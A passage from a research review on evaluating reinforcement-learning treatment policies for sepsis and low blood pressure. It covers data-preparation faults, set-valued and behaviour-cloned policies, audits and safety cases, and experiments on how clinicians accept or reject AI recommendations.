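The team looked for aggressive recommendations by listing those that clinicians had followed at most 1% of the time in the same state. It found 15 and examined one closely. Patients in this state had mostly normal measurements apart from a mildly raised white cell count. Clinicians usually gave them about 30 mL of fluid in four hours, roughly enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min.

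One of these patients was recovering from heart bypass surgery. By twenty hours into her stay, clinicians had stopped or greatly reduced the fluids and vasopressors they gave her after the operation. Her scans had shown signs of fluid in the lungs, and she soon received diuretics to remove it. She went home in good condition. The policy would have restarted the fluids and vasopressors, which risked putting more fluid into her lungs. Her five simulated stays were also odd. Vasopressors act within half an hour, but her simulated blood pressure barely changed in the four-hour block after the dose, and two of the stays ended within four hours of it.

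The other patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour, and also had pneumonia. Twelve days after the recorded period, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died shortly afterwards. In all five simulated courses he was alive at 90 days. The policy controlled only fluids and vasopressors, neither of which treats cancer.

Two charts cannot show that a model is generally faulty, so the team checked each suspicion across the data and found three problems.

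The data preparation cut every stay off after 20 four-hour blocks and entered the patient's 90-day outcome immediately afterwards, as if the stay had ended there. The model's inputs don't include how long a patient has been in intensive care, so it spread these artificial endings over the whole stay and predicted too many early discharges. Ji and colleagues note that comparing average lengths of stay, as the AI Clinician's developers did, can miss this fault.

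For the bypass patient, the algorithm recommended a treatment with a high vasopressor dose. Only six patients in the same state in the training data had received that treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 13 died. The algorithm compared 100% survival with 92% and chose the rare treatment. But if the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time (0.92⁶).

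In the 100 states where the AI Clinician's recommended treatment was rarest, the data contained about six examples of that treatment per state, compared with 155 of the most common treatment. Clinicians most often gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, while the policy recommended one in 87. Small samples may therefore explain part of the AI Clinician's general preference for vasopressors.

*Discharge without weaning.* Clinicians normally take patients off vasopressors and watch them before they leave intensive care. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% of the recorded ones and 52.8% of the simulated ones ended with the patient on a vasopressor. Each four-hour block stored only the highest dose given, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last block may have been counted as leaving on it.

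All three faults come from data preparation or the handling of small samples, so researchers can correct them and retrain the policy. The original policy's high estimated value did not indicate any of them.

### Decision regions for low blood pressure

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of disagreements before clinicians reviewed any, by having their policy make recommendations only where clinicians already differ among themselves. They used data from 15,653 intensive care stays, considered the hours when mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, and allowed four choices: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both.

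1. An algorithm learns how much weight w to give each measurement by predicting clinicians' choices. The similarity of two patients x and x′ is then exp(−‖wx − wx′‖²), which is 1 if they match on every weighted measurement.
2. An hour counts as a decision point if at least two treatments were each given to 20 or more patients with a similarity of at least 0.95.
3. The algorithm groups decision points into regions. It splits a region if patients who received different treatments also differ too much in their average measurements.
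4. Reinforcement learning then picks a treatment for each region.

This reduced 102,844 hours to 19 decision regions, few enough for a clinician to check them all. It also left more evidence for evaluation, with an effective sample size of 705 to 785 on a scale where current practice had 1,000. However, the splitting rule allows differences of up to one standard deviation between treatment groups, four times the usual limit of 0.25 that Spear and colleagues applied. Patients in the same region may therefore still differ in severity.

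Some recommendations made clinical sense. In region 2, blood pressure was only slightly low, and lactate, urine output and oxygen needs were unremarkable. Clinicians tended to give vasopressors there. The policy had three versions, each trained on a different reward, and two of them recommended no treatment. The team thought clinicians might be reacting to the blood pressure reading alone.

In regions 6 and 7, the policy recommended both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses. Patients in region 6 also needed a lot of oxygen, so clinicians had reason to fear that more fluid would enter their lungs. In regions 17 and 18, where patients had the lowest pressures, two versions of the policy recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any treatment probably led to a poor outcome there. Gottesman and colleagues traced the same recommendation to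 a lack of untreated patients among the very sick, so the data need checking before anyone considers a trial.

The team also read the notes of 50 patients from around the time of a disagreement to find out why clinicians had departed from the policy. The notes contained general plans, such as weaning the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for specific choices. A reviewer who explains a disagreement from the chart is therefore often guessing at the clinician's reasoning.

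### Policies that return several treatments

A policy that must name one treatment will name one even when two are practically equal, and the result looks like a disagreement with every clinician who chose the other. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, proposed policies that return every treatment close enough to the best:

π(s) = {a : Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V\*(s)}

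V\*(s) is the highest value achievable from state s, and ζ is the loss the designer will accept. Q(s, a) is the value of treatment a if the clinician makes the worst permitted choice at every later step. Without this pessimistic assumption, small losses could accumulate. A clinician who gave up 5% of the remaining value at each of ten decisions would keep 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original value.

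With ζ = 0.05, half of the states in their sepsis data had more than one acceptable treatment. Healthier patients had more options on average. Many of the grouped treatments were neighbouring fluid doses, which the critical care physician on the team found reasonable for some patients. Such cases can be removed from the list of disagreements, since a trial would find little difference between the treatments.

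The policy sometimes rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to doing nothing. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference. This grouping needs more suspicion than the others because hidden confounding by severity could produce the same result.

Two treatments can also look equivalent because there is too little evidence to separate them. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, deal with this for single decisions by using confidence intervals. Their rule keeps every treatment whose upper limit reaches the highest lower limit. Suppose these are the estimates for one group of patients:

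| Treatment | Estimated survival | Confidence interval | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More norepinephrine | 79% | 74% to 84% | Yes |
| More fluid | 76% | 70% to 82% | Yes |
| Both | 72% | 52% to 92% | Yes |
| Neither | 62% | 55% to 69% | No |

The highest lower limit is 74%, so only "neither" is removed from the list. "Both" has a lower estimate than fluid alone but remains because few patients received it. A reviewer should read the list as the treatments that the data cannot rule out as best, not as equivalent treatments. If the intervals are valid and there is no hidden confounding, the list contains a best treatment with at least the chosen probability.

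Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tried their methods on 32,480 trauma records, where the decision was whether to give a massive blood transfusion. All the resulting policies had estimated values close to that of clinicians' own decisions. The preferred policy left the choice open for 15% of new patients and recommended a single option for the rest.

### Policies built from common practice

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) start from what clinicians usually do. They fit a decision tree that predicts clinicians' choices, so that each branch ends in a group of patients who tend to receive similar treatment. The simplest policy gives everyone in a group that group's most common treatment. A clinician can read the tree and ask whether it omits something that influenced the clinicians' choices.

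They compared such policies with four offline reinforcement learning methods on the first 24 hours of sepsis care, and repeated the analysis on 50 random splits of the data. Values again range from −100 to +100.

| Policy for sepsis | Average estimated value | Average effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Observed practice | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| One of the three most common, in clinicians' proportions | 75.1 | 629 |
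| Whichever of the three most common had the best outcomes | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four offline reinforcement learning methods | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 2 |

Random treatment had the highest estimated value, which shows how little these estimates mean when the effective sample size is tiny. All three treatments in the table's fourth row were common, but the effective sample size fell from 629 to 7 once the algorithm chose among them by outcome.

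Always giving the most common treatment produces a small and uncertain gain in sepsis, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9. The result is firmer in rheumatoid arthritis, where the same approach improved a disease activity index by about 1.8 points. On that index, 10 points separates low from moderate activity. The effective sample size was 406, compared with 3 to 7 for the reinforcement learning methods.

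Such a policy disagrees only with clinicians who depart from the majority, so it suggests the hypothesis that less variation in treatment would help. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounding is still possible. For example, an unrecorded complication could lead to both unusual treatment and a worse outcome.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments, and a separate model picks the one with the best predicted outcome. The estimated gain over clinicians was 0.214 on a scale from −1 to 1. Taken literally, that would cut mortality from 15% to below 5%, so reviewers should treat it with the same suspicion as the AI Clinician's original score.

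*Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) proposes using a small set of real patients, each representing a typical situation, to inspect a policy that departs further from practice. Reviewers can then see in which situations the policy differs from what clinicians do, without reading thousands of charts.

### An audit of the response to rising lactate

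Reviewers can also change one measurement and see how the recommendation changes. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* calls this a counterfactual audit. Because the guidelines use lactate to guide resuscitation, the audit checks whether the recommended treatment increases as lactate rises. For each test patient, the audit set lactate to 15 levels, from two standard deviations below the mean to five above, and left everything else unchanged.

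HCT-RL, the paper's preferred model, increased treatment steadily, by about 10% in total. MedDT, which learns to reproduce clinicians' doses from patients' earlier measurements and treatments, reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high levels before partly restoring it. Yet MedDT did better on the standard measures, matching clinicians' doses more closely and scoring 65.3 under fitted Q-evaluation, compared with 63.4 for HCT-RL.

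The paper attributes MedDT's behaviour to comfort care. Lactate is often very high in dying patients, whose clinicians may withdraw vasopressors, and a model that imitates the records can learn to do the same for patients who might recover. This is plausible, but the records did not label patients' goals of care, so the paper could not confirm it. The paper also describes the result as a fall in vasopressor dose, although this test measured fluid and vasopressor doses combined. In a further test that isolated vasopressors, HCT-RL raised the dose more steeply when falling blood pressure came with a faster heart rate and rising lactate than for low pressure alone, while MedDT's response barely differed between the two situations.

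The lactate test checks only the direction of the response, so a policy that doubled every dose would pass. Changing lactate alone can also create combinations of measurements that no real patient has. The paper treats the audit as a safety screen and still calls for prospective validation of any model that passes.

### A safety case for the AI Clinician

In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) built part of one for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Experts defined four hazardous choices, and the team then counted how often clinicians and the policy made them. Central venous pressure, in the table, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

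| Situation | Hazardous choice | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low arterial and central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

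The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous choices than clinicians in three of the four situations. The team then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice. Over the whole data set, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous choices, the original policy 20,079 and the retrained policy 18,929. The retrained policy still made 88% as many as clinicians because the penalty discouraged these choices but did not forbid them.

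When clinicians make a "hazardous" choice more than half the time, the definition of "hazardous" may include deliberate decisions. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have chosen to tolerate it. Some dying patients probably remained in the data. The team did not compare the outcomes of safe and unsafe choices, so the counts measure agreement with the experts' rules.

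The estimated values in the same study are hard to believe. They were 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. If the study used the 2018 scale, 0 means that about half the patients died, and 99.5 means that almost none would. The hazard counts are more useful because they don't rely on such estimates, and because a hospital that disputes a threshold can change it and recount.

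### From a disagreement to a treatment hypothesis

Inspection should end with a claim that a trial could refute. The bypass patient's state provides enough numbers to write one out.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults in intensive care who meet the criteria for sepsis, with mostly normal measurements and a mildly raised white cell count |
| Change | 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min over the next four hours |
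| Comparator | About 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor |
| Outcome | Death within 90 days |
| Expected harm | Fluid in the lungs, and side effects of a vasopressor in patients without low blood pressure |
| Supporting cases | 6 patients received the change and none died; 161 received the comparator and 13 died |
| Refuting finding | No fall in mortality in a trial with about 1,000 patients in each group, enough to detect a fall from 8% to 5% |

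Written this way, the hypothesis can be tested, but a trial would not be worthwhile. The difference in survival could easily be chance, the patients do not have low blood pressure to correct, and the likely harm is serious. The change also combines two treatments, so even a positive trial would not show which one helped.

Region 2 of the low blood pressure study gives a better candidate. Its patients have a pressure just under 65 mmHg and no other worrying signs, and the proposed change is to withhold vasopressors rather than give them. The outcome could be death within 30 days, with kidney injury as the expected harm. Higher mortality without vasopressors would refute the hypothesis. Clinicians already make both choices for similar patients, so a trial would not expose anyone to an unfamiliar treatment. Before proposing one, researchers would still need to report how many patients in the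 region received each treatment and how ill each group was.

Zhang and colleagues point out that recommendations this short could become guidelines that clinicians follow without a computer at the bedside. A trial could therefore test the recommendations without the software.

### How reviewers can be wrong

Reviewers judge a recommendation by what they already believe about the disease, so they may reject a correct idea because it is unfamiliar. The lactate paper cites a trial in which fewer patients with injured lungs died when they were ventilated with smaller breaths than was traditional. A reviewer who relied on the older practice could have rejected a policy that recommended smaller breaths.

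Reviewers may also accept a false idea that sounds right. The AI Clinician's developers pointed to trials of treatments that improved blood pressure or oxygenation without improving survival, and those treatments would probably have passed inspection. Fluent explanations increase this risk. In the language-model policy above, a separate model writes the rationale after the choice is final. The policy's developers say the rationale does not describe how the system chose, so a convincing one is not evidence that the treatment works.

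The value of inspection depends on how often reviewers approve bad ideas and reject good ones. Suppose 10 of 100 disagreements point to a better treatment. If reviewers approve 6 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, 18% of the approved ideas are right, up from 10% before review, but four good ideas are lost. If they approve a third of each group, the proportion stays at 10% and the review only shortens the list. None of these studies measured such rates, which would require trials of both rejected and approved ideas.

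Reviewers can reduce the harm from wrongly rejecting an idea by recording why they rejected it. The recommendation for the bypass patient was based on six cases and a model that wrongly predicted when patients leave intensive care. Anyone with the data can confirm both faults. The objection to more fluid in region 6 is based on clinical judgement, which new evidence could overturn, so reviewers should keep that idea on file.

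## Experiments on clinicians who receive recommendations

Inspection can remove some bad recommendations before a trial, but decision support still depends on clinicians rejecting the bad ones that remain and using the good ones. Several groups have tested whether clinicians do this, mostly with written cases.

The main concern in these experiments is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. A clinician may act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Anchoring is related but subtler. A clinician who would have chosen a vasopressor dose of 0.10 µg/kg/min may settle on 0.20 after seeing a suggestion of 0.25, and still believe she rejected the suggestion. Selective acceptance means taking some recommendations, or parts of them,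 and leaving the rest. Decision support depends on selective acceptance, but patients benefit only if clinicians tend to accept the good advice.

### Acceptance rates and the value of review

Suppose a policy and a group of clinicians disagree about 100 patients. The policy's treatment is better for 60 of them and the clinicians' own choice is better for the other 40. Let p be the proportion of good recommendations (0.6 here), a the rate at which clinicians accept good ones, and b the rate at which they accept bad ones. Then

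patients who get the better treatment = 100 × [p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)]

| How clinicians respond | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Patients who get the better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 40 |
| Accept everything, as automation would | 100% | 100% | 60 |
| Tell good from bad fairly well | 80% | 20% | 80 |
| Accept half, regardless of quality | 50% | 50% | 50 |
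| Reject almost everything | 20% | 10% | 48 |
| Prefer whatever looks familiar | 30% | 60% | 34 |

Review can therefore make care safer, make no difference, or remove most of the benefit. In the last row, patients do worse than if the clinicians had never seen the recommendations. This could happen if the good recommendations are unfamiliar and the bad ones resemble the clinicians' old habits. If all mistakes are equally harmful, review improves on automation only when clinicians block more bad recommendations than good ones.

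It is hard to tell which row a hospital is in from its overall acceptance rate. Clinicians who distinguish good recommendations from bad fairly well accept 56 of the 100, and clinicians who accept half at random accept 50, yet the results differ by 30 patients. An experiment has to measure the acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations separately, which requires some way of knowing which were good.

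### Sepsis doses with and without advice

The earlier sepsis experiments had no such standard, so they measured only whether advice changes treatment. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour in written cases. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation listing the five most influential measurements. Different doctors saw different versions of the same case.

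When doctors saw the AI Clinician's recommended doses, their fluid prescriptions differed from those made without advice by an average of 90 mL an hour, and their vasopressor prescriptions by 0.05 µg/kg/min. Adding an explanation had no visible further effect, with differences of 85 mL an hour and 0.05 µg/kg/min. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the advice more closely than those who rated them as useless. A developer who relies on a satisfaction survey could therefore easily misjudge how an explanation affects prescribing.

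Recommending a lower dose than doctors gave unaided also made their prescriptions more alike, while recommending a higher dose made them more varied. When the AI Clinician departs from usual practice, it mostly recommends more vasopressor, so it could increase the variation that its developers hoped to reduce.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four real patients. The researchers had retrained the AI Clinician on newer data and picked patients for whom it recommended something other than the usual treatment. The clinicians decided on the first patient without its advice and on the other three with it. Their choices matched the policy's 42% of the time with advice and 33% without.

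That small average difference conceals four ways of responding:

- Seven clinicians never changed a decision because of the advice.
- Twelve negotiated, accepting one drug but not the other, or changing the dose or the timing.
- Three followed the advice completely when they were unsure and dismissed it when they were confident.
- Two accepted at least part of it every time.

When clinicians negotiate a recommendation, they may give a treatment that an evaluation of the policy alone did not cover. One clinician agreed with a small dose of norepinephrine but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond. If the policy's advantage comes from giving the vasopressor early, this compromise removes it. Retrospective estimates of the policy's value do not apply to the compromise, and no one has estimated how patients fare under it.

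With advice, the clinicians also departed from common practice more often, but not necessarily to follow the policy. In 50% of decisions made with advice, they agreed with the choice that most senior physicians had made unaided, compared with 63% of decisions made without advice. Only six of the 36 advised decisions that departed from that majority choice matched the policy completely. With 24 participants, these differences could be due to chance.

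Eight clinicians said they expected the system to follow the guidelines, and some lost trust in it when it did not. A learned policy is of interest mainly where it departs from usual care, so these clinicians were most inclined to reject it where it might improve care. Eleven clinicians wanted to gather more information first, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether the circulation would respond to fluid. Such a test could settle a disagreement with evidence that was not available to the policy.

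### Wrong advice about treatment

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) separately measured clinicians' acceptance of good and bad advice about antidepressants. Five experts scored 24 drugs for each of five invented patients, with 0 for a poor choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 1 for the best. The team then gave 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, 17 cases based on these patients. Five cases had no recommendation, and the other twelve had one supposedly from a machine-learning model. The recommendation was the experts' top choice in eight cases and a poor choice in four.

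| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 |
| Correct advice | 0.384 |
| Incorrect advice | 0.299 |
| All cases with advice | 0.356 |
| Following every recommendation | 0.667 |

Incorrect advice lowered the score by 0.058, while correct advice raised it by 0.027, a gain that could be due to chance. At these rates, advice must be correct more than about 68% of the time to help on average (0.058 / (0.058 + 0.027)). The advice in this experiment was correct two-thirds of the time, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Clinicians would have scored almost twice as well if they had accepted every recommendation. However, the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, which prevented clinicians from learning how far to trust the advice.

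Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with an explanation listing the features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. General scepticism did not raise scores. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, but scores fell as familiarity rose.

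If explanations do not help clinicians spot bad advice, a system could hide the advice most likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians decided whether to give patients with acute respiratory failure antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. An AI model estimated how likely each condition was. After three cases without the model, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all its predictions or only the correct ones, with a message in place of each wrong one saying that the model deferred to them. The table covers the decisions for which the researchers had marked the prediction as harmful. They deliberately marked about 11% of these wrongly.

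| Display | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Untreated despite needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions ended the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although each had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the change from that baseline. The comparison between the two displays is stronger because it was randomized. That comparison is relevant to policies that leave the choice open when there is little evidence, because clinicians may treat such patients differently than they would have without the system.

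*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study in which 68 professionals, 59 of them nurses, each accepted or rejected 21 recommendations. They accepted 84% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones, even though they learned after every case whether the advice had been right. In the example above, these rates would give 70 patients the better treatment, more than automation would but far fewer than careful review would. Participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. A hospital therefore can't assume that clinicians will reject a recommendation they doubt.

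Studies of diagnosis, where researchers can know the right answer, show that automation bias can be large. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and sometimes wrong afterwards. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%.

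Clinicians would have made some of the mistakes they share with a system even without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of consultations if they could see its suggestion and 40% if it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Deference can also help. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, AI support corrected 384 mistakes and introduced 46 across 1,300 readings of ear images.

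### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors in conditions closer to the bedside. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors worked one at a time in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation, and could then revise the prescription. The researchers also asked whether the doctor would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

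The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves and made two of them unsafe, with far too much or too little of a drug. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase vasopressor for a patient who had high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where the doctor let the recommendation stand and asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues think a senior colleague would probably have stopped those recommendations, which is a reasonable assumption where one is available.

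The false alarms matter more as unsafe advice becomes rarer. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is unsafe and doctors stop them at the same rates. Of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and 276 of the 950 safe ones, so about seven out of eight interventions would block safe advice. Blocking safe advice does little harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good, but if the policy is better than usual care, patients lose almost a third of its benefit.

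The experiment tested only gross errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that when the team tried out the cases on other doctors beforehand, 93% of their judgements agreed with the intended safety rating. A policy that gave slightly too much vasopressor to every patient would be much harder to catch. The doctors in the experiment also had no time pressure, and the researchers explicitly asked them whether to stop each recommendation, which would not happen on a busy ward.

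Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the doctors, showed that those doctors looked more at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe. They did not look more at the explanations, or return to the chart or the patient to find out what was wrong. Requests for a second opinion rose from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. When the nurse argued for the unsafe recommendation, only two doctors, both junior, gave in.

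Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with less obvious errors, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. Its recommendations improved on the original clinicians' decisions overall but performed significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions with one of three types of advice from the system. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have done so 31.8% of the time if they had followed every recommendation.

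These physicians clearly filtered out bad advice. But the comparison with blind acceptance does not show that they decided better than they would have without advice, because a reviewer can catch most of a poor system's mistakes and still not benefit from using it.

### Learning from patients who recover

Clinicians who use a system for months might notice from their patients' poor outcomes that its advice is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each a new drug. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

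| | Drug works equally well for everyone | Drug has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with / without the drug | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share treated, "high" / "low" sensitivity | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Correct effectiveness score (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Physicians' score, "high" / "low" sensitivity | 70 / 51 | 68 / 47 |

The physicians followed the labels and continued to believe them. Their own decisions made the error hard to see, because they saw many patients recover after treatment and had few untreated patients for comparison, which makes a useless drug look effective. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, roughly 16 of the treated patients recovered, and only about seven patients were left untreated.

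The physicians knew nothing about the disease except the labels and the recoveries, so some deference to the system was sensible, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments also had no group without AI, and people overrate useless drugs even without AI when most patients recover anyway. But the difference between the two labels is clear evidence that an AI classification can outweigh outcomes that physicians see. Learning from experience should be even harder in septic shock, where outcomes come later and depend on many other treatments.

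### Agreement with experts and benefit to patients

Vinas and colleagues knew how well their drug worked because they had programmed its effects. The other treatment experiments relied on expert judgement or standard practice. Jacobs and colleagues scored agreement with five specialists. Festor and colleagues had intensive care doctors validate which doses were unsafe, and Jabbour and colleagues combined diagnoses from physicians' chart reviews with the standard treatment for each condition.

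These experiments are fair tests of whether clinicians notice advice that contradicts established knowledge. They cannot show that patients would live longer, and they are least suitable for testing the recommendations that motivate learned policies. If some patients needed less fluid than experts believe and a policy recommended less, an expert panel would mark the advice as wrong and credit the clinicians who rejected it. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually high or low dose might be right for some patients.

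### Whether bedside review is automation under another name

Critics of decision support can object that a clinician's approval is often a formality. If she accepts nearly every recommendation, patients receive nearly the same treatment as they would from an automated system, while the hospital claims a safeguard that does little. She is also responsible for decisions she had little part in making, and may have a legal duty to oversee them. On this view, a policy used as decision support needs as much evidence as one that controls the pump directly.

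A low override rate does not establish this, because even a perfect reviewer would override only 1% of advice that is right 99% of the time. Clinicians in the sepsis experiments did not accept every recommendation. Seven of the 24 clinicians in the think-aloud study ignored the advice altogether, and the doctors in the simulated ward stopped more than a quarter of the safe recommendations. With an untested sepsis policy, rejecting good advice may be as serious a problem as accepting bad advice.

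The objection is stronger for systems that clinicians have come to trust. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and many then followed the wrong ones. A policy that performs well for months would create the same conditions, but clinicians would see far more cases and have less time for each. Festor and colleagues also began with a safe recommendation, but how doctors behave after one good recommendation is weak evidence of how they behave after hundreds.

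Defenders of bedside review reply that hospitals can change these habits through how they present advice, how much time they allow and what evidence they provide. There is good evidence that presentation matters, but its effects are hard to predict, and a display that a designer might choose to protect clinicians' independence can lead to worse treatment choices. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians who received a less prescriptive type of advice chose the optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who received simple recommendations, a significant difference.

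There is less evidence on time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe, as participants moved closer to the wrong output. The study may have had too few cases to detect a change in frequency. Zhao asks researchers who study decision support to record how the system presents its advice and how long clinicians take to respond, which would make such effects easier to measure.

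In these experiments, listing the measurements behind a recommendation did not help clinicians reject bad advice. Information from outside the system, such as an ultrasound scan or a senior colleague's opinion, looks more useful, but none of the experiments tested whether it leads to better decisions.

Together, the experiments suggest that bedside review catches most gross errors when doctors have time and know to look for them, but misses many plausible-looking errors and blocks some good advice. A hospital that relies on bedside review should test how well it works with its own system by planting unsafe recommendations in a simulation, as Festor and colleagues did.

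How often clinicians should override a policy also depends on the evidence for it. In the study by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors rated how important different types of evidence were to their use of an AI system, giving randomized trials 3.3 on a five-point scale and observational evidence 3.0. A doctor has little reason to set aside her own judgement for a policy that no one has tested on patients. But if a trial had shown that following the policy saves lives, frequent overrides could lead to more deaths.

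## Randomized trials of treatments that learned policies favoured

Several large randomized trials have tested general strategies that the AI Clinician and the OVISS rule tended to favour, such as starting vasopressin earlier or giving less fluid, although none used either policy. Their results can count against a broad treatment hypothesis drawn from a policy, but they do not show whether the policy itself, which varies treatment with each patient's condition, would improve care.

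### VASSPR and the timing of vasopressin

Doctors had reasons to consider earlier vasopressin long before any algorithm recommended it. In the Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial of 2008, adding the drug to norepinephrine helped only patients with less severe shock, who were on less than 15 µg of norepinephrine a minute (about 0.19 µg/kg/min for an 80 kg patient). This was a subgroup result, and hospitals went on using very different thresholds for starting vasopressin.

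VASSPR compared two of those thresholds in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Each hospital alternated monthly between recommending that clinicians start vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and recommending that they wait until it reached 0.4. A random draw decided which threshold each hospital used first. Patients kept the threshold that was in force when they first received a vasopressor, even if the hospital switched the next day. The alternation should largely cancel out differences between hospitals or seasons.

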